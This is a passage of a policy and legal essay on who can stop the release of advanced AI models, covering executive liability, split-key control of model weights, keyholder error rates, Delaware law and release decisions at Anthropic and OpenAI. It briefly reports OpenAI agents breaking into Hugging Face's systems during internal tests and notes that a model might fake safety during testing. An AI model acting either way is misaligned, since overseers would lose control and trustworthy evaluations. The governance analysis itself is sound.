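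Reason objects that a company forced to act against its financial interests can't stay profitable, which would also ruin the public fund that owned half of it. That depends on how much the company gives up. The delay costs shareholders 1.3% of the company's value, which would not threaten its survival.

### Deciding what is safe enough

Nobody can certify that an advanced model is safe, and an executive should not go to prison over a standard that experts can't state. But negligence law has long worked without an exact definition of safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver for weather warnings. Few tugboats carried one, yet the court found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Courts could therefore hold an AI company to a reasonable standard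 even if all its rivals were careless. The paper adds that voluntary standards, such as the US government's framework for managing AI risk, can help a court decide what is reasonable.

The tugboat court knew the price of a radio and the value of the cargo, but a court judging an AI release would have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened, and expert witnesses would disagree. This is a reason to judge executives mainly on whether they looked for evidence of risk and responded to it, and to reserve prison for lies and deliberate violations. But a rule about procedure alone would let the chief executive in the delay case release the system immediately, so the law also has to specify how much danger justifies how much delay.

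### Insurance and indemnity

Companies usually promise to pay their executives' legal costs and buy insurance for the rest. Delaware lets a company reimburse damages and fines if the executive acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reason to think the conduct was illegal. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves.

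Insurers could in principle charge reckless companies more or insist on better safety. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people across the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered. Insurance may also change how executives behave. Chen Lin, Micah Officer and Hong Zou (2011) studied Canadian companies, which disclose how much insurance their directors have. Companies with more cover made takeovers that investors liked less, and tended to overpay. Executives who already planned risky deals might have bought more insurance, so the cover may not have caused the bad takeovers.

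The law can partly prevent executives from passing their penalties on to their companies or insurers. British rules forbid financial firms to pay a regulator's fine for an employee or to insure against one, and a prison sentence can't be transferred to anyone else. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would void contracts that make customers and suppliers cover a developer's liability, but that clause would not by itself stop a developer from insuring its own executives.

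A ban on insurance also has a drawback for victims, because an executive can rarely pay for even a small part of the damage from a large disaster. Victims recover more from an insured company than from an executive's personal assets.

### Excessive caution and hidden information

Executives who bear the blame for a disaster but receive little of a model's benefit may delay its release too long. Medicine offers some evidence. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), studied elderly heart patients in US states that had adopted legal limits on malpractice suits. Hospital spending fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering care that protected them from lawsuits and did little for patients.

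Most AI executives hold shares that reward speed, so some extra caution from liability would only offset that bias. But the right amount of liability is hard to find. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They prefer to judge decisions by the evidence available at the time rather than by outcomes, but concede that people with too much at stake will still choose whatever is easiest to defend.

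Executives might also avoid learning about dangers. If a written warning creates liability, a manager can ask staff to report by telephone or to skip the test. A law can reduce this by treating a missing test as a violation in itself and protecting employees who object. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep objectors' names out of public records to protect them. Executives would still benefit from secrecy if inspections were rare.

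### Moving to another state or country

A company can easily escape a duty written into company law by reincorporating in another state, because the state of incorporation sets its directors' duties. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. Food and drug law is harder to avoid because it applies to products sold in the country, wherever the seller is incorporated. A safety duty could likewise cover anyone who offers a model to people in the country.

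That would not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only inside a foreign laboratory. Strine also worries that small countries will sell AI companies legal protection, as tax havens do, and wants the rich democracies to agree on common rules. American states may compete in a similar way. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for some mass-casualty disasters, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

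### Evidence that liability changes conduct

The best evidence concerns the liability of parent companies. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company does not have to clean up a subsidiary's pollution merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary. Courts in some parts of the country had previously held parents liable more readily, so the ruling gave parents there new protection and changed little elsewhere. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared subsidiaries across these areas and found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents had gained protection. Those subsidiaries had invested less in equipment to reduce pollution, and they were not producing more.

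This supports Strine's plan to trace liability up the chain of owners. It is weaker evidence about executives, because their personal liability did not change. Chemical emissions, unlike AI disasters, are also regular and measurable, so a parent company can predict what it will owe.

Direct evidence on executives is weaker. The Bank of England's regulatory arm surveyed financial firms for its 2020 evaluation of the senior managers regime, and about 95% said the regime was improving individual behaviour. But firms are unlikely to tell their own regulator otherwise, and the survey had no comparison group. Regulators have imposed few penalties, which could mean either that managers take more care or that regulators seldom act.

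Certification has had mixed results. In the summer of 2002, US regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found that share prices barely reacted, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures. Beverly Hirtle (2006) looked only at banks, whose risks are hard for outsiders to judge, and found that their shares rose by 0.3% to 0.6%. AI companies are at least as hard to judge as banks, so outsiders might learn more from their executives' signatures than from those at most companies.

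Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, managers manipulated profits less through accounting estimates and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts late in the year to reach the same targets. Certification may not be the cause, because the law contained many other provisions and the scandals themselves had frightened managers. Even so, the study suggests that AI executives who must certify test results may choose easier tests.

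### What a workable duty would specify

A workable duty would fall on one executive who has real authority to hold a model back and whom the company has named to a regulator in advance. The duty would need at least the following terms.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Beneficiary | People outside the company whom the model could kill, injure or cause serious loss |
| Standard | Take any precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, counting outsiders' losses in full |
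| Trigger | A written assessment finds at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, or nobody has made an assessment |
| Enforcer | A public regulator that receives the assessment and notice of the release date beforehand |
| Remedy | An order to wait; a personal penalty for the decision, whether or not harm follows; prison only for lies and deliberate violations |

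In the delay case, the 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster triggers the duty. Testing costs $2 billion and prevents $3.5 billion in expected harm, so the executive must wait. A second delay would cost another $2 billion but prevent only $50 million more in expected harm, so the duty would then allow release. Unlike OpenAI's mission-only rule, the duty has a stopping point. The cost of waiting should include users' losses from the delay, and if those exceeded $1.5 billion, the executive could release at once.

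The result still depends on the probabilities. If testing would lower the chance of disaster by only 0.3 percentage points, it would prevent $1.5 billion in expected harm, and the executive could release the model without it. Someone whose pay does not depend on the launch should therefore estimate the probabilities, and an executive who used a different figure should have to give written reasons. A regulator could challenge reasons that no competent person would accept, but it would have to tolerate some honest mistakes.

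The size and timing of the penalty also matter. Suppose the chief executive owns 1% of the company, a stake worth $1 billion, and would be $13 million better off by releasing immediately. A penalty imposed only after a disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening, would have to exceed $1.3 billion to change the decision. The executive could not pay that, especially after the disaster had made the shares worthless. If the regulator penalised the decision itself and caught one such release in five, a penalty of $65 million would be enough. Abarca's £81,620 fine would be too small in either case. An order to wait avoids these calculations if the regulator learns of the planned release in time.

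## How escrow and split authority over a release would work

A regulator that can order a company to delay a release must learn of the release in time to do so. Split authority removes that problem because the company needs other people's consent before it can release the model. The idea borrows from escrow, in which a third party holds something and hands it over only when conditions the parties agreed on in advance are met.

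A house buyer, for example, may pay the price to an escrow agent, who passes it on once the seller has signed over the house. Business customers use escrow to protect themselves in case a software supplier collapses. A hospital that depends on a small company's program would like a copy of the source code, which programmers need to repair the program, but the company keeps it as a trade secret. The company therefore deposits the code with an agent, who gives it to the hospital only if the company goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program.

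Escrow for an AI release would keep the model inside the company until the agreed tests were complete, whereas source-code escrow releases a company's code to others if the company fails.

### What the keyholders could hold

The simplest arrangement is a legal one, in which its charter or a contract forbids the company to release a model without a keyholder's consent. This costs little to set up, but nothing physically prevents the company from releasing the model anyway. The keyholder would have to learn of the plan and persuade a court to stop it.

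The company could make split authority harder to ignore by encrypting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and dividing the cryptographic key among several people. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. If the key is a number that any two of three people should be able to recover, the company can draw a sloping line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at that number, then give each person a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can use their points to redraw the line and see where it crosses the axis. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any number.

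The company needs a working copy of the model to test it, and whoever controls that copy doesn't need the key. Divided keys would be more useful for controlling the servers that provide the model to customers, which would run only a model that enough keyholders had digitally signed. A separate cloud provider would have to enforce this check, because the company's engineers could remove it if the company ran the servers.

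Executives' pay could support either arrangement. The company would put part of each bonus into escrow, and executives would lose it if they released a model without consent. In the delay case, a chief executive who owns 1% of the company gains $13 million by releasing at once. Losing more than $13 million in escrow would outweigh that gain if the agent were certain to discover the release, as with a public one. If the agent discovered only half of unauthorised internal releases, the sum would have to exceed $26 million. Escrowed pay would not give the agent power to stop a release, and a founder with billions might accept the loss.

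### A design for the delay case

The company in the delay case could use the following arrangement, which draws mainly on a proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues for an independent team inside each laboratory. The team would have the same access as an employee, outside funding, and the authority to halt a short, published list of actions. The time limits and the choice of keyholders are invented.

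The company's charter lists the actions that trigger the need for consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues would include training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases above a stated level of capability, and any use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (a sealed testing environment). In the example, the charter also lists the first use of a new model by the company's own staff.

When the model is ready, the company sends the keyholders its test results, the raw logs, any written objections from staff, and its estimates of the danger with and without more testing. The keyholders' time limit starts only once they decide the file is complete. They can also test the model themselves. Everyone agrees on what result would count as a pass before testing begins, so nobody can change it later.

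Three outsiders hold keys: a government testing body, a private evaluator and a trust with a public purpose. The company needs any two of them to consent to a release. Mixing keyholders is useful because each kind has its own weakness. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, warns that giving the decision to the US government alone would invite political interference. In June 2026 the government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 without a systematic evaluation, after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. Sexton also considers the $15 million budget of the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, too small for reliable assessments. Private evaluators may be quicker, but they can end up approving releases without real scrutiny if the laboratories pay them.

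In the example, the keyholders have thirty days to answer. Silence counts as refusal, but after thirty days a named substitute takes over the silent keyholder's vote. If silence counted as consent, a company could send the keyholders more documents than they could review and wait, while counting it as refusal with no substitute would let them block a model without giving a reason. American drug regulation treats the regulator's silence as consent at one stage and refusal at another. A company may begin testing a new drug on people thirty days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.

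A keyholder who refuses a release must state what evidence would change their mind. The refusal ends when the company supplies that evidence, or after ninety days unless the keyholder gives new reasons. Sexton likewise wants decisions to block a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

Emergencies need a faster route. If hackers are exploiting a flaw that the new model could help repair, a single keyholder can let named defenders, such as the operators of a power grid, use the model for fourteen days. If a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, a single keyholder can halt it for a few days. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only an independent body extend the halt.

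The company can appeal a refusal to a standing panel, which decides within ten days whether a reasonable person could have refused on the evidence. The panel does not judge the danger afresh, because that would make it another keyholder with the power to overrule the rest.

Each keyholder records their decision and reasons before seeing the others' answers, and the keyholders publish a summary. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose recording a supervisor's decisions not to act. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

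All participating laboratories pay the keyholders through a common fund that an independent body manages, so no laboratory can punish a refusal by withholding payment. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that no contributor to a related body provide more than 20% of its budget, which requires at least five contributors. Keyholders serve a fixed term, and only the independent body can dismiss them. They must wait before taking a job at a laboratory they have supervised.

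In the delay case, two keyholders accept the safety staff's estimate and refuse consent until the tests are complete. The company finishes testing on the ninetieth day, the estimated chance of disaster falls to 0.3%, and the keyholders consent. Shareholders are $1.3 billion worse off and may replace the directors, but the new board would also need the keyholders' consent.

The charter could also tell the keyholders to require only precautions whose burden is smaller than the harm they prevent, so that the keyholders do not insist on a second delay.

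### Budgeting for ninety days

Keyholders may hesitate to refuse a release if they think a delay would bankrupt the company. Sharma advises boards to have the chief financial officer model a ninety-day delay before they approve any launch. The analysis should cover which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers, and what would happen to its cash, financial forecasts and staff pay. Sharma chose ninety days as a stress test, not as the right length for every delay.

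The company in the delay case could then keep enough cash to pay its bills for ninety days. It could also promise customers delivery within a set time after the keyholders consent, instead of on a fixed date. Neither step would recover all of the $2 billion in lost business, but both would help the company survive a refusal.

A company that binds itself alone may also fall behind competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stop powers take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed up, as many treaties do. Until then, each laboratory could publish the conditions it intends to meet, so that outsiders would notice if it ignored them.

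### How often the keyholders would be wrong

Suppose each keyholder approves 20% of unsafe models and refuses 10% of safe ones. If two keyholders must both consent to a release and their mistakes are independent, they release 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of unsafe models. But they also block 19% of safe models, because both approve a safe model only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

If any two of three keyholders can approve a release, an unsafe model passes when exactly two are wrong (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6%) or all three are (0.8%), for a total of 10.4%. The same calculation gives a 2.8% chance that they refuse a safe model.

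| Arrangement | Unsafe models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 20% | 10% |
| Two independent keyholders, both must consent | 4% | 19% |
| Three independent keyholders, any two can consent | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Two keyholders, both must consent, but one copies the other half the time | 12% | 14.5% |
| Five keyholders, all must consent, but four copy the first half the time | 2.6% | 26.7% |

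The best arrangement depends on what each mistake costs. Releasing the delay-case model too early has a combined cost to everyone of $1.5 billion, which is $3.5 billion in expected harm minus the $2 billion saved by not waiting. Holding back a safe model for ninety days costs $2 billion and prevents no harm. If one model in ten is unsafe, a company with no keyholders would cause an average total loss of $1.5 billion over ten releases. Requiring two consents would raise that loss to about $3.5 billion, almost all of it from delaying safe models. Requiring two of three possible consents would cut it to about $0.7 billion.

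Larger dangers justify a stricter rule. On the same assumptions, requiring approval from both of two keyholders is better than requiring it from two of three if each wrong approval costs more than about $46 billion. Wrongly approving a model that could help start a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 might cost more than that, since the ninety days of testing would then prevent $112 billion in expected harm.

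These figures hold only if all three keyholders are outsiders. If the company held one of the three keys and always voted for release, it would need only one of the other two to agree, and 36% of unsafe models would pass.

Copying does similar damage. Suppose two keyholders must consent, but half the time the second repeats the first one's answer without checking. An unsafe model then passes 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12% of the time, compared with 4% for two independent keyholders. Adding keyholders who behave the same way helps little. Four would still approve 4.3% of unsafe models. It takes five to do better than two independent ones, and those five would refuse 27% of safe models.

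Keyholders can copy one another without meaning to, for example by relying on the same test or hiring the same consultants. They may also become less careful because someone else is checking. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warn in *How to design an AI ethics board* that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on such a board. If each of two keyholders relaxed enough to approve 45% of unsafe models, together they would approve about 20%, no better than one careful person.

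For their approvals to be independent, the keyholders of an AI release need to assess it separately as well as sign separately. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how NASA has critical software checked by a team with its own methods, managers and budget. AI keyholders could likewise run different tests and submit their decisions before they confer.

### Whether Delaware law allows it

A stop power takes away some of the authority that Delaware law gives the board, so its validity can depend on the document that creates it.

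The main dispute concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. In 2014, the day before its shares began trading, it signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The agreement required the board to get his consent for 18 kinds of action, including large loans, the annual budget and the appointment of senior officers. A shareholder sued in 2023. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024), a judge of the Court of Chancery, struck down those consent rights because together they meant the board could do almost nothing without the founder.

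The company argued that every contract restricts a board, just as a lender may forbid a borrower to pay dividends. Laster answered that a commercial deal with an outsider differs from an arrangement about who governs the company. The founder's agreement was not part of any commercial transaction, and the board could not end it. Laster did not decide whether a shorter list of consent rights would have been valid. The company could have put most of the founder's consent rights in its charter, or attached them to a single "golden share" with special voting rights.

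A requirement for consent to dangerous releases is much narrower than the founder's 18 rights. But releasing models is an AI company's main business, so a court might still find that the requirement limits the board's judgment too much.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) removed much of this uncertainty for agreements with shareholders by adding section 122(18) to the state's corporation law. A company can now promise a current or prospective shareholder that it will not take a specified action without the consent of a named person or body. The company must receive something in return, and its charter must not forbid the promise. An AI company could therefore take an investment from a foundation and promise in return not to release certain models without an independent evaluator's approval.

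The amendment leaves several weaknesses. It allows remedies against the company but not its directors, who keep their fiduciary duties when they decide whether to perform or break the contract. If an AI company broke its promise, the foundation might struggle to prove financial loss, so the contract should entitle it to a court order stopping the release.

Section 122(18) does not cover an evaluator that contracts other than as a shareholder. The Delaware General Assembly noted that companies can still make such agreements under their ordinary power to contract. But that power, unlike section 122(18), does not expressly override the rule that the board manages the company. A court might therefore ask again whether the contract was really an arrangement about who governs the company.

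The Delaware Supreme Court has not settled that question. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that the court reversed the ruling against Moelis & Company in January 2026 because the shareholder had sued too late, nine years after the agreement. The company could lawfully have put the consent rights in its charter, so the agreement was at worst voidable, meaning it remained in effect until someone challenged it successfully. The court did not decide whether a prompt challenge would have succeeded.

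An escape clause can also weaken a valid consent right. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, approved a settlement that let an insurance company's board act without its founders' consent if the board reasonably decided that its fiduciary duties required it. The founders would normally get notice and a hearing first, and could challenge the decision in court. Under the same clause, an ordinary board in the delay case could argue that it owed shareholders the $1.3 billion.

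A charter provision is safer, because the board then lacks the power to release the model alone. Directors and a majority of shareholders could later amend the charter, unless it required a larger vote. A golden share would also help, because Delaware law gives the holders of a class of shares a separate vote on amendments that would harm that class's special rights.

A keyholder who shares the board's power under the charter also shares its duties. In an ordinary company, those duties could favour the shareholders and an immediate release. The charter should therefore combine the keyholder's power to stop a release with either a public benefit purpose or a rule that safety decisions serve only the mission.

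### Similar arrangements in medicine and defence

Other industries already require outside or specially protected people to approve commercially valuable decisions.

| | Who decides | Who pays them | What gives the decision force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medicine batches | A Qualified Person | Usually the manufacturer | The company cannot legally sell an uncertified batch |
| Clinical trials | A monitoring board advises the sponsor | Usually the sponsor | Regulators and doctors will later see the results |
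| Foreign-owned US defence contractors | Proxy holders | The contractor | The government can withdraw the contractor's security clearance |

In the European Union, a Qualified Person must certify each batch of medicine before it goes on sale. EU law requires manufacturers to have at least one such person, with a relevant degree and practical experience. The Qualified Person confirms that the company made and tested the batch in line with the law and the medicine's licence. Authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects this duty.

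Qualified Persons are often employees, so they depend on the company they check. The system can still work because the licence specifies what makes a batch acceptable. Nobody has written a comparable specification for a safe AI model. An employee in the same role at an AI company would have to rely much more on personal judgment and would find it harder to defend a refusal to the boss.

Many large clinical trials have a monitoring board of outside experts who look at the results while the trial is running. The company paying for the trial normally does not see which treatment is doing better until the end. In December 2006, the board for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib found that 82 patients taking the drug had died, against 51 in a comparison group of about the same size. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent around $800 million.

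The monitoring board could only recommend stopping the trial, but its advice was hard to ignore because the board had better information than Pfizer's managers and regulators would eventually see the deaths. AI companies usually run their own tests and decide which results to share. Copying the medical model would mean having an outside team run the most important tests and send the results directly to the keyholders. The comparison is limited because trial monitors can count deaths in two similar groups, while AI testers have to predict a disaster that has never happened.

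A foreign company that buys an American defence contractor may have to give up control of it to protect military secrets. Under a proxy agreement, the owner transfers its votes to at least three US citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company or its owner. The government must approve them, and they also serve as directors. The owner can still receive profits and keeps a say in a few major matters, such as a sale of the business.

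This is the closest of the three to split authority, because investors own a profitable company but people independent of them control it. The owners accept the arrangement because the contractor would otherwise lose its secret government work. Most AI companies depend less on one customer, so the threat would have to come from someone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers refuse to deal with laboratories that reject supervision.

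### Narrow triggers and internal use

A company can weaken the power to stop a release by defining "release" narrowly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models almost weekly. If only a "new model" needs consent, a company could reach the same result without it through a series of updates. Limits based on computing power can also become outdated. According to Ball, many such limits failed to cover early reasoning models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training.

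Ball would regulate the whole company instead of individual models, so the rules would also cover models that only its own staff use. Developers could choose supervision by a private body authorised by the government, and in return would gain protection from some lawsuits over misuse by customers. This protection gives companies a reason to accept outside checks, but it also reduces the liability that might otherwise make them careful. Competing supervisors could also attract business by being lenient, and Ball proposes safeguards against this.

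Internal use matters because a model can do harm before any customer has it. A rule about public releases would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests. But if two keyholders with the error rates above had to approve every experiment, they would hold up 19% of the safe ones. It would be better to require their approval only before a large increase in what the model can reach, such as its first use by staff or its first connection to the internet.

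### Missing information

Keyholders who rely on the company's file will miss any danger it doesn't show. If the file doesn't show the danger in one out of ten unsafe models, even a hundred keyholders who trust it will approve at least 10% of unsafe models. Even an honest company's file can miss a danger. Schuett and colleagues mention that a future AI system might only pretend to be safe during testing.

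Access to raw logs and separate tests would reduce this problem. Employees should also be able to warn the keyholders privately. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could receive such warnings, for example from an engineer whose manager has threatened dismissal over a reported flaw. They add that at least one member would need experience handling whistleblowers, because mishandling a complaint could make matters worse.

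### Deadlock and capture

If two keyholders must both agree to a release, a disagreement or a vacancy can cause deadlock. If an empty post counts as a refusal, whoever appoints the keyholders can block releases by not filling it. If it counts as consent, the company benefits from keeping the post empty. Naming substitutes in advance solves most of the vacancy problem.

A charter can also name someone to break a tie. Laster cites *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), in which the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a charter provision that let a company's general counsel resolve board deadlocks. A general counsel would be a poor choice to break a tie over an AI release, because they usually report to the chief executive.

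A company may ask again after a refusal. If two independent keyholders consider an unsafe model afresh each time and have a 4% chance of both approving it, the chance that they approve it within five attempts is 18%. The company should therefore have to supply new evidence with each repeat request.

Companies can also bypass the people who are supposed to check them. Schuett and colleagues recount that in 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board for AI and policing technology, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Legal power to stop the plans would have given the members an alternative to resigning, although using such a power can mean years in court, as Ben & Jerry's independent board found in its disputes with the company's owner.

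Capture, in which keyholders come to share the company's interests, is harder to notice. To check for it, Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They concede that supervisors will never be fully independent, because the people able to judge an advanced model have often worked for an AI lab or hope to.

A long run of approvals without a refusal can be a warning sign. Two independent keyholders with the error rates above would mistakenly refuse about one safe model in five, so they would have only a 4% chance of approving fifteen safe models in a row. Fifteen straight approvals might mean that a company's keyholders were unusually accurate, but outsiders would have good reason to check whether they were still willing to refuse.

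## Who can stop a release at AI companies today

No leading AI company requires outside keyholders to consent to every release. At six large developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI), executives decide whether a model is ready. OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release, and Anthropic needs the approval of an independent trust in one unusual case. At the other four, only executives and ordinary company directors can refuse a release.

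### Four kinds of power

People can have four powers over a release: to advise the decision-maker, to make the decision, to stop a release that the decision-maker wants, or to replace the decision-maker. In the delay case, safety staff can advise ninety days of testing, and the chief executive can ignore them. To stop a release, a body that can only replace the chief executive has to learn of the plan, win a vote and appoint a successor before the launch. The threat of dismissal may still make a chief executive more careful, if the people who hold that power care about safety and seem willing to use it.

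### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial stake in the company, elects four directors. The company's seven founders control the election of the other three. The Trust and the founders hold these powers through special shares that carry votes but no claim on the company's money.

The trust holds the only Class T share, which has no expiry date. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees in office that October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Trustees choose their own successors, though the founders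 helped pick the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust has four of the board's seven seats, the smallest possible majority, but it does not fully control one of them. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and put the matter to a vote of employees. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most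 of the board.

The trust can therefore count on only three seats if the committee and the staff oppose it. Employees who own shares gain from quick releases, as the amoral drift argument predicts, but many may have joined Anthropic because it promised to be careful.

A vacancy weakened the trust further in 2026. Jay Kreps resigned from one of its four board seats in May, and the seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie under the charter in force before the share sale. If the six had split evenly over a dangerous release, Amodei could have cast the deciding vote on his own management's plan. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

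Anthropic's founders get their power from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide. New share issues cannot dilute it. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of them each year. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest partners, hold mainly nonvoting shares.

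Ordinary investors therefore can't dismiss the board for holding a model back, although they could in the delay case. But Anthropic's founders also have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of the company. A 1.4% stake in the delay case's company would lose about $18 million if the company waited. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their personal loss to under $4 million.

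### Who can change or enforce Anthropic's trust

When Anthropic set up the trust, it allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, according to the 2023 description published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Investors who disliked the trust's decisions could in principle have used this rule to weaken it.

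It is unclear whether that rule survived the company's preparations to sell shares. loops found no such override in the September 2026 charter. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required consent from the trust and from large majorities of other shareholders, so any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret until Anthropic filed it with its prospectus the following month. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties, which leaves open whether the trust must always be one of them.

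If an override remains, who could use it depends on which votes count. If the Class F share counted, public investors could not reach a supermajority without the founders, because investors hold at most 49.9% of the general vote. The founders would also need the support of many investors to overrule the trust. If only ordinary shares counted, investors might be able to overrule it without the founders.

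The trust agreement also limits who can go to court to enforce it. Sharma reports that an investor or group needs at least 10% of the relevant votes, not counting the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. They must have held that much for a year and keep it until the lawsuit ends. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can enforce the agreement separately.

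This is a far higher bar than the $2 million in shares needed to sue a listed public benefit corporation over its duty to balance interests. Before the November 2026 sale, Reuters reported an expected value of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. If half of that were in voting shares, a 10% holding would cost $75 billion. Someone who first bought shares in the sale could not meet the one-year requirement before November 2027. The rule protects the trustees from investors who want to harass them into speeding up releases, but it also keeps a charity from suing to make negligent trustees do their job.

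### How Anthropic decides on a release

Anthropic's trustees influence a release mainly by advising the company and choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. The September charter also gave the trust advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, is too broad in describing the trust as able to block important decisions.

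Anthropic's internal advisers include its Frontier Red Team, which examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee model safety. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust had elected.

Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans for development or release are acceptable. The board can overrule them, as any company's board can. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such decisions to go to the board.

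The policy makes one exception, which applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the risk report, according to Sharma. In the delay case, suppose the chief executive admitted the 1% chance of disaster but argued that a rival was about to release an equally dangerous model. The trust could withhold its approval, and under the policy the company could not then proceed on that argument.

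The exception covers the excuse that companies in a race are most tempted to use, and it requires consent from people whom investors did not choose. But a chief executive who simply judged the model safe enough would not need that consent. Management therefore has a reason to argue that its own safeguards are good, even when it is hurrying because of a competitor. Someone also has to decide whether a report relies "heavily" on the comparison. Sharma asks who ensures that the company obtains the approvals before proceeding, and how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement.

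The requirement is also easier to remove than the trust's right to elect directors, because it is in a company policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person acting for him then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the charity that controls the company, can overrule that decision. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee require new precautions or halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

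This power to stop a release is stronger than the committee's original one, which OpenAI granted in September 2024 and which let the committee delay a release "along with the full board". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that its remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues". That extends beyond catastrophes and could include a chatbot that harms its users' mental health.

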